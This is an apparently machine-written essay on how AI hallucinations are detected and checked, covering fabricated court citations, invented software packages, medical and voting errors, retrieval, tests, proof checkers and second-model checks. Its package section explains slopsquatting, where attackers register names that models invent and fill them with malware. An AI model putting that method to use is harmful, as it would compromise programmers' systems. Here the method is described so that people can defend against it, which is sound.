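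Repeating the check helps only if the model doesn't miss the same error every time. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tested two checkers on mathematics papers that contained errors their authors later corrected. Both checkers still missed roughly 40% of the known errors after eight attempts. They also reported several other problems per paper, some of which may have been real. The test was demanding, since the papers' authors had overlooked these errors before publishing.

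A strict checker can compensate for an unreliable writer if there are enough attempts. The checker in *QED* accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs in one set of experiments. But a low acceptance rate doesn't show that the accepted proofs are right. A mathematician or a formal proof checker has to verify them.

### What the detection theorem rules out

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) proves that detecting hallucinations is usually impossible for a detector that learns only from correct statements. The detector starts with a list of possible worlds, each defined by the statements that are true in it. It receives true statements from the actual world one at a time, and it can test whether the model would produce any particular statement. After each true statement it receives, it guesses whether the model ever produces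 a false one. It succeeds if its guesses are always right from some point on.

The earlier number game, in which at most one whole number is invalid, shows why this is hard. If the model being tested can produce any whole number, it hallucinates only if one of them is invalid.

Suppose an adversary presents 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and so on, leaving out 4. The detector must eventually report a hallucination, because otherwise it would fail if 4 were invalid. The adversary then presents 4 and starts leaving out a larger number, until the detector reports a hallucination again. If this continues forever, every number eventually appears, so the model never hallucinated, but the detector raised infinitely many false alarms.

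Karbasi and colleagues prove that a program can detect another model's errors exactly when the true statements would eventually allow a program to identify the actual world. Few collections of worlds permit this. Since a program can eventually avoid producing errors in the same game, detecting another model's errors is harder here than avoiding one's own.

The paper's example of an impossible case is mistaken, though this doesn't affect the theorem. In the example, each world consists of the multiples of some number. The smallest number presented will eventually identify the world, so detection is possible.

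If the detector also receives false statements labelled as false, it can succeed for any list of worlds. It classifies the model as reliable until it finds a statement labelled false that the model would produce. The proof assumes that every possible statement eventually appears with a label.

The impossibility result does not rule out useful error detection in deployed models. It concerns a detector that must judge a whole model, and it counts a model as hallucinating if even one of its infinitely many outputs is false. Almost any real chatbot hallucinates by this definition, so there is rarely any doubt about the answer. Users want to know whether a particular answer is wrong, and a detector that catches most errors would help them even though it fails the theorem's standard. Semantic entropy, for example, detects some errors without labelled examples. Karbasi and colleagues suggest studying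 whether a detector could tell when the share of false outputs exceeds a limit.

The positive result is also weaker than it seems. It sets no limit on how long detection takes, and until the right label arrives, the detector will treat a faulty model as reliable. It also doesn't explain how labels for some statements could help with others, which is why labels are useful in practice. DeepSeekMath-V2 could learn from marked proofs because an invalid step in one proof often resembles invalid steps in others. By contrast, a thousand corrected birthdays might teach a model when to decline to answer, but wouldn't help it work out another person's birthday.

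## Harmful fabrications and the outside checks that catch them

A model can't work out a birthday it never learned, but anyone with the birth certificate can check the date. This is an external check, which tests an answer against something the model did not produce. External checks matter most where a false answer does harm, and the right check depends on the error. For example, searching for a court case can show that a model invented it, but won't reveal that a model misread a real case.

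### Court cases that never took place

In 2023, two New York lawyers used ChatGPT for research on an injury claim against the airline Avianca. The brief they filed cited at least six court decisions that did not exist, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* and *Martinez v. Delta Airlines*. The airlines were real, and the fake opinions carried the names of real judges. These details come from *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris.

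When the court questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted supposed copies of the opinions. ChatGPT had written these too, and they contained more false citations, so they provided no check from outside the model. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to every judge they had falsely named. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that another New York judge, Linda Kevins, later warned that bogus opinions waste the time and money of courts and opponents and may harm the reputation of the judges named in them.

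Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases involving hallucinated material by late November 2026. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of the year, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the fall largely to better models and tools, and thinks the total is fairly small, all things considered.

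The decline is believable, but the latest figures could rise as he finds more cases. The database also covers only documents in which a court or tribunal addressed the problem, so it can't show how many false citations went unnoticed. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), written for the nonprofit Free Law Project.

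An invented case is the easiest legal error to catch. The Free Law Project runs a free lookup service that can compare a citation with more than 18 million others. Other mistakes require more work:

| Mistake in a legal filing | What can catch it |
|---|---|
| The cited case does not exist | A search in a database of cases |
| The case is real but does not support the argument | A careful reading of the case |
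| A later court has overturned the case | A citator, which tracks how later decisions treated it |
| The argument gives up a point the client could have won | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

Hicks describes a test by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes dropped good arguments or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. A brief can have these faults even when every case it cites is real, so checking that the cases exist will not catch them. As models invent fewer citations, this check will catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

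### Software packages that do not exist

Programmers build on packages, which are ready-made software they download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Models that write code often name packages to install, and some of the names are invented. Spracklen and colleagues measured this with 16 models and 576,000 code samples. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) recounts that commercial models in the study invented 5.2% of the packages they mentioned and open models 21.7%. The study found 205,474 different invented names.

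Churilov put the same questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. The models invented 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they mentioned. The best result was almost the same as the best from 2024, but the one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, no longer did much worse than the commercial ones. None of these rates measures what the strongest models can do, because the test included smaller models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and ran GPT-5.4-mini with minimal reasoning.

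In January 2026, the security researcher Charlie Eriksen registered an npm package called "react-codeshift", which had never existed although 237 code repositories already referred to it. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen explains the invented name as a blend of jscodeshift and react-codemod, two real packages for rewriting code automatically. He traced it to a single upload of 47 sets of instructions that a language model had written for AI agents, programs in which a model carries out tasks such as running commands. Other people copied the instructions, so the 237 repositories reflect a single error.

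A new name made from familiar parts is useful when a developer is naming a project, but it is an error when the model recommends it as something that already exists. The error can be dangerous because an attacker can register the name and fill the package with malicious code, a tactic known as slopsquatting. *PackMonitor* (2026) notes that attackers can collect the names that popular models invent most often instead of guessing which ones programmers might type. Registration requires only an email address, and neither PyPI nor npm reviews first-time uploads. Churilov estimates that searching for such names on the scale of his own study would cost about $1,160.

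In an earlier demonstration, a researcher named Lanyado published a harmless package under the invented name "huggingface-cli". It received more than 30,000 downloads in three months, according to the security company Aikido, and Alibaba had copied the package's install command into one of its public repositories. Eriksen's package had far fewer downloads, with about 74 on the first day, which he attributes mostly to automated scanners, and between one and four a day after that. He believes these later downloads came from agents following the copied instructions, though a few curious people could account for some of them.

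Attackers do not seem to register most invented package names. Churilov accidentally left his own list public for six months, so he could compare published names with unpublished ones. About 1% of each group had been registered within six months, and his data rule out publication raising that share by more than 2.5 percentage points. But an attacker needs only one name that enough people install. At least 23 of the names that models suggested had once hosted malware, which the registries later removed, and someone registered another with malware after his tests.

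Looking up a name in the registry before installing a package catches an invented name only until someone registers that name. After that, the lookup finds the attacker's package, so a programmer also has to check who published the package, when, and whether it does the job. Training methods that use the registry to label names as real or invented have the same weakness, because an attacker can change a name's label to "real" by registering it.

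A lookup can also raise false alarms. Earlier versions of Churilov's study counted 127 names that all five models had invented, but 26 came from correct code. The name in a Python program's import line can differ from the name of the package that supplies it. For example, programs load the image library OpenCV with "import cv2", but the package is called "opencv-python". After checking against the live registries and correcting such cases, Churilov reduced the count to 104.

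Retrieval, which searches for relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, can prevent some invented names. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models, some very small, invented 24.7% of the Python packages they recommended. Retrieval cut this to 11.5%. Having the models refine their own answers cut it only to 19.0%, about the same as making them always pick the most probable token (19.3%).

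### Medical and household advice

In 2024, Google published an example of a brain scan report written by its medical model Med-Gemini. The report mentioned old damage in the "basilar ganglia", a body part that does not exist. The basal ganglia are structures deep in the brain, and the basilar artery supplies blood to the brainstem. The phrase looks like a blend of the two, though Google said that "basilar" is a common mistake for "basal" that the model had learned from its training data. Both explanations are plausible, and the phrase alone isn't enough to tell which is right.

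A dictionary of anatomical terms would catch this error, because no such structure is listed, but it would miss damage placed in the wrong real structure or on the wrong side of the head. Only someone who looks at the scan can catch those errors, so a radiologist is the more important check, even when every term in a report is real.

In 2023, a recipe bot run by the New Zealand supermarket chain Pak'nSave accepted household products as ingredients and proposed a drink that would have given off a poisonous gas. The products were real and the instructions followed the normal form of a recipe. That form works for most groceries because foods that are safe separately are usually safe together, but household chemicals can react with each other.

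A filter that allows only food would have stopped this recipe. A program that has to handle other products could check each mixture against a database of dangerous reactions, but it would catch only the reactions listed there. A cook can't safely test such advice by trying it.

### Voting rules from the last election

Chatbots can get voting questions wrong by giving rules that were true until recently. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six chatbots 15 practical questions about voting in each of ten US states, in English and Spanish, in June 2026. All six could search the web. Of the English answers, 71% were accurate and complete, 16% were accurate but left out something a voter might need, 6% were outdated, and 6% were wrong for other reasons. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% of its English answers accurate and complete, and Meta's Muse Spark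 did worst, with 61%.

Only 55% of the Spanish answers met that standard, mostly because more of them left out details. These rates probably overstate the problem nationwide, since the researchers chose states partly for their recent changes in the law. They also asked each question only once, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

Many of the errors applied an old rule to the new election. Five of the six chatbots said that Arizona voters had five business days after Election Day to resolve a problem with the signature on their ballot. That had been the rule, but in 2026 the limit was five calendar days. A voter who trusted the answer could have missed the deadline by two days. Muse Spark twice gave the date of the election as 4 November 2026 instead of 3 November. The previous year's elections had been on 4 November, so the model may have combined the old day with the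 new year.

Chatbots also left out exceptions that they could state when asked. Utah asks voters to write a four-digit identification number on postal ballots, but officials can still count a ballot without it by checking the signature. When asked about this rule, chatbots mentioned the signature in 10 of 12 answers. Of 36 answers to more general questions about voting by post, nine mentioned the number, and only four of those explained the exception. Full Fact found the same kind of omission when chatbots gave one UK nation's rule as if it applied everywhere.

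The best check is the current page of the state or county election office. A chatbot that searches the web may still rely on outdated pages and documents instead, because these often stay online. Only a third of the answers that cited no source were complete, but among the leading models the choice of sources mattered less than one might expect. The two most accurate chatbots were GPT-5.5, with 95% of its citations from government pages, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, with 38%.

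Developers can also give a model current information directly. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes supplying ChatGPT with data from Democracy Works, an organisation that compiles voting rules with election officials and watches for changes. This addresses the cause of the Arizona error if the data is current and the model uses it. The States United Democracy Center found that answers about elections were becoming more accurate but still often failed to direct voters to official sources, which leaves voters without an easy way to check the answers.

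### A real source that does not support the claim

Retrieval is good at establishing that a source exists. It is less good at ensuring that the model reports the source correctly. In Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, models had to cite a source for every factual claim about law, research papers and medical guidelines. A claim counted as a hallucination if the source was missing or wrongly described, or if it did not support the claim. For coding questions, the researchers instead counted responses with an invented package, function or argument. These are the hallucination rates for the two models tested with and without web search:

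| Questions | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search | GPT-5.2, thinking | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research papers | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Claude's average, but with search Claude did slightly worse on coding and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal questions.

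On research papers, search cut the share of Claude's claims with a missing or wrong source from 38.6% to 7.0%, and GPT-5.2's from 28.1% to 6.4%. The share of claims that the source did not support fell proportionally less, from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude and from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2. Subtracting the bad references from the totals in the table leaves about 23% of Claude's claims and 46% of GPT-5.2's that, even with search, cited a real, correctly described source that did not support them.

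In one such claim, a model cited the right paper for SimpleQA, a set of factual questions used in several studies of guessing. But it wrote that the questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper requires answers that do not change over time. A reader who checks only the title and authors will miss the error.

Part of the problem is that many research papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open directly from the links they found, so they may have filled in details they had not read. Better tools could reduce this. A language model with web search did the judging. It agreed with human annotators on whether a source supported a claim 87.9% of the time, while the two annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but misjudgements of this size can't explain a fall from 84% to 30%.

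The questions were also deliberately hard, and each conversation had two follow-up questions. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later in the conversation. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 with thinking and web search reached 95.1% accuracy on the short questions of SimpleQA. Retrieval thus nearly solves the problem when one page states the answer in a sentence, but it helps much less when the model has to interpret a long document.

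Specialised products also hallucinate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which legal research systems with retrieval still hallucinated in 17% to 33% of cases.

### Program tests and proof checkers

Running a program is a stronger check than reading about it, because the result does not depend on anyone's interpretation. Fan and colleagues' examples of invented functions include "read_jsonl" in pandas, a common Python library for handling data. If a program calls it, Python stops with an error. But if the call is in code that runs only when a file is damaged, tests with undamaged files will not reach it.

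A test can also miss a fault in code that it does run. Suppose a model writes a function that counts every year divisible by four as a leap year. It gives the right answer for 2023, 2024 and 2000, but the wrong one for 2100, because a year that ends a century is a leap year only if 400 divides it. The function is wrong for three years in every 400, or 0.75%. If a programmer tests it on n years picked at random, the chance of missing the fault is

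P(missed) = (1 − 0.0075)ⁿ

With 100 test years, this is 47%. A programmer who knows the calendar would test 2100, so well-chosen cases can catch errors that many random ones miss. For an invented package, though, running the code is the wrong first step, because installing the package may be enough for an attack to succeed.

A proof checker can verify a claim for every case at once. Someone writes the claim and its proof in a formal language, and the checker tests whether each step follows logically from the assumptions and earlier steps. If it accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from its assumptions, however long or strange the argument is. A model can therefore combine known results in ways nobody has tried, and the checker will reject the invalid combinations.

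The proof checker doesn't test whether the formal statement expresses what its author meant. If the statement defines a leap year as any year divisible by four, the checker will accept a proof that a function matching that definition is correct. Similarly, a proof checker confirmed the formal part of Mason and Anand's theorem about supervision, but not the informal conclusion they drew from it.

A person who understands the subject still has to read the formal statement and its definitions. These are usually far shorter than the proof, so reading them takes much less work than checking every step. Most of what people ask chatbots, such as how to vote in Arizona, has no formal version to check.

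### Asking another model

A second model is an external check in the sense that the first model did not produce its answer. It is also cheap and works on almost any question. How much it helps depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. If each is wrong on a share e of questions, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

P(both wrong) = e² + ρ × e × (1 − e)

If two models each get 10% of questions wrong, both are wrong on 1% of questions when their errors are independent, 5.5% when the correlation between their errors is 0.5, and 10% when they always fail together. Comparing their answers still reveals a problem when they are wrong in different ways, so the comparison misses an error only when both give the same false answer.

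Invented package names are a direct measure of such shared errors. In the 2024 study by Spracklen and colleagues, 81% of the invented names came from only one of the 16 models, so a second model would probably not have suggested most of them. But Churilov found that all five models he tested, which came from four companies, invented the same 104 names. Each model gave roughly 40,000 responses, and about 860 to 1,360 of them contained an invented package. There are so many possible names that five models guessing independently would almost never produce the same one.

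When models from different companies invent the same package name, it is probably because they learned the same naming habits from similar text. Eriksen, discussing "react-codeshift", notes that convincing names are easiest to invent where naming conventions are predictable. This overlap also helps attackers, because registering one invented name can catch users of several companies' models.

Tan and colleagues found much less overlap on factual questions, where Llama shared fewer than one in ten of Qwen's consistent errors. This figure and the 104 names measure different things, so they do not give a general rate of shared errors. They do suggest that a second model is useful for checking facts that one model has confused, but is a poor substitute for the registry when checking a plausible name.

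Models that search the web can still share an error if they rely on the same outdated material. In the voting test, chatbots gave accurate and complete answers about North Carolina between 27% and 87% of the time, counting both languages, so a voter with a poor answer could often have got a better one from another chatbot. For Arizona, no chatbot exceeded 70%. De la Fuente and colleagues suggest that current information about Arizona's rules was hard to find, which would affect every model that searched for it. An Arizona voter who compared chatbots could have received the same expired deadline from five of them.
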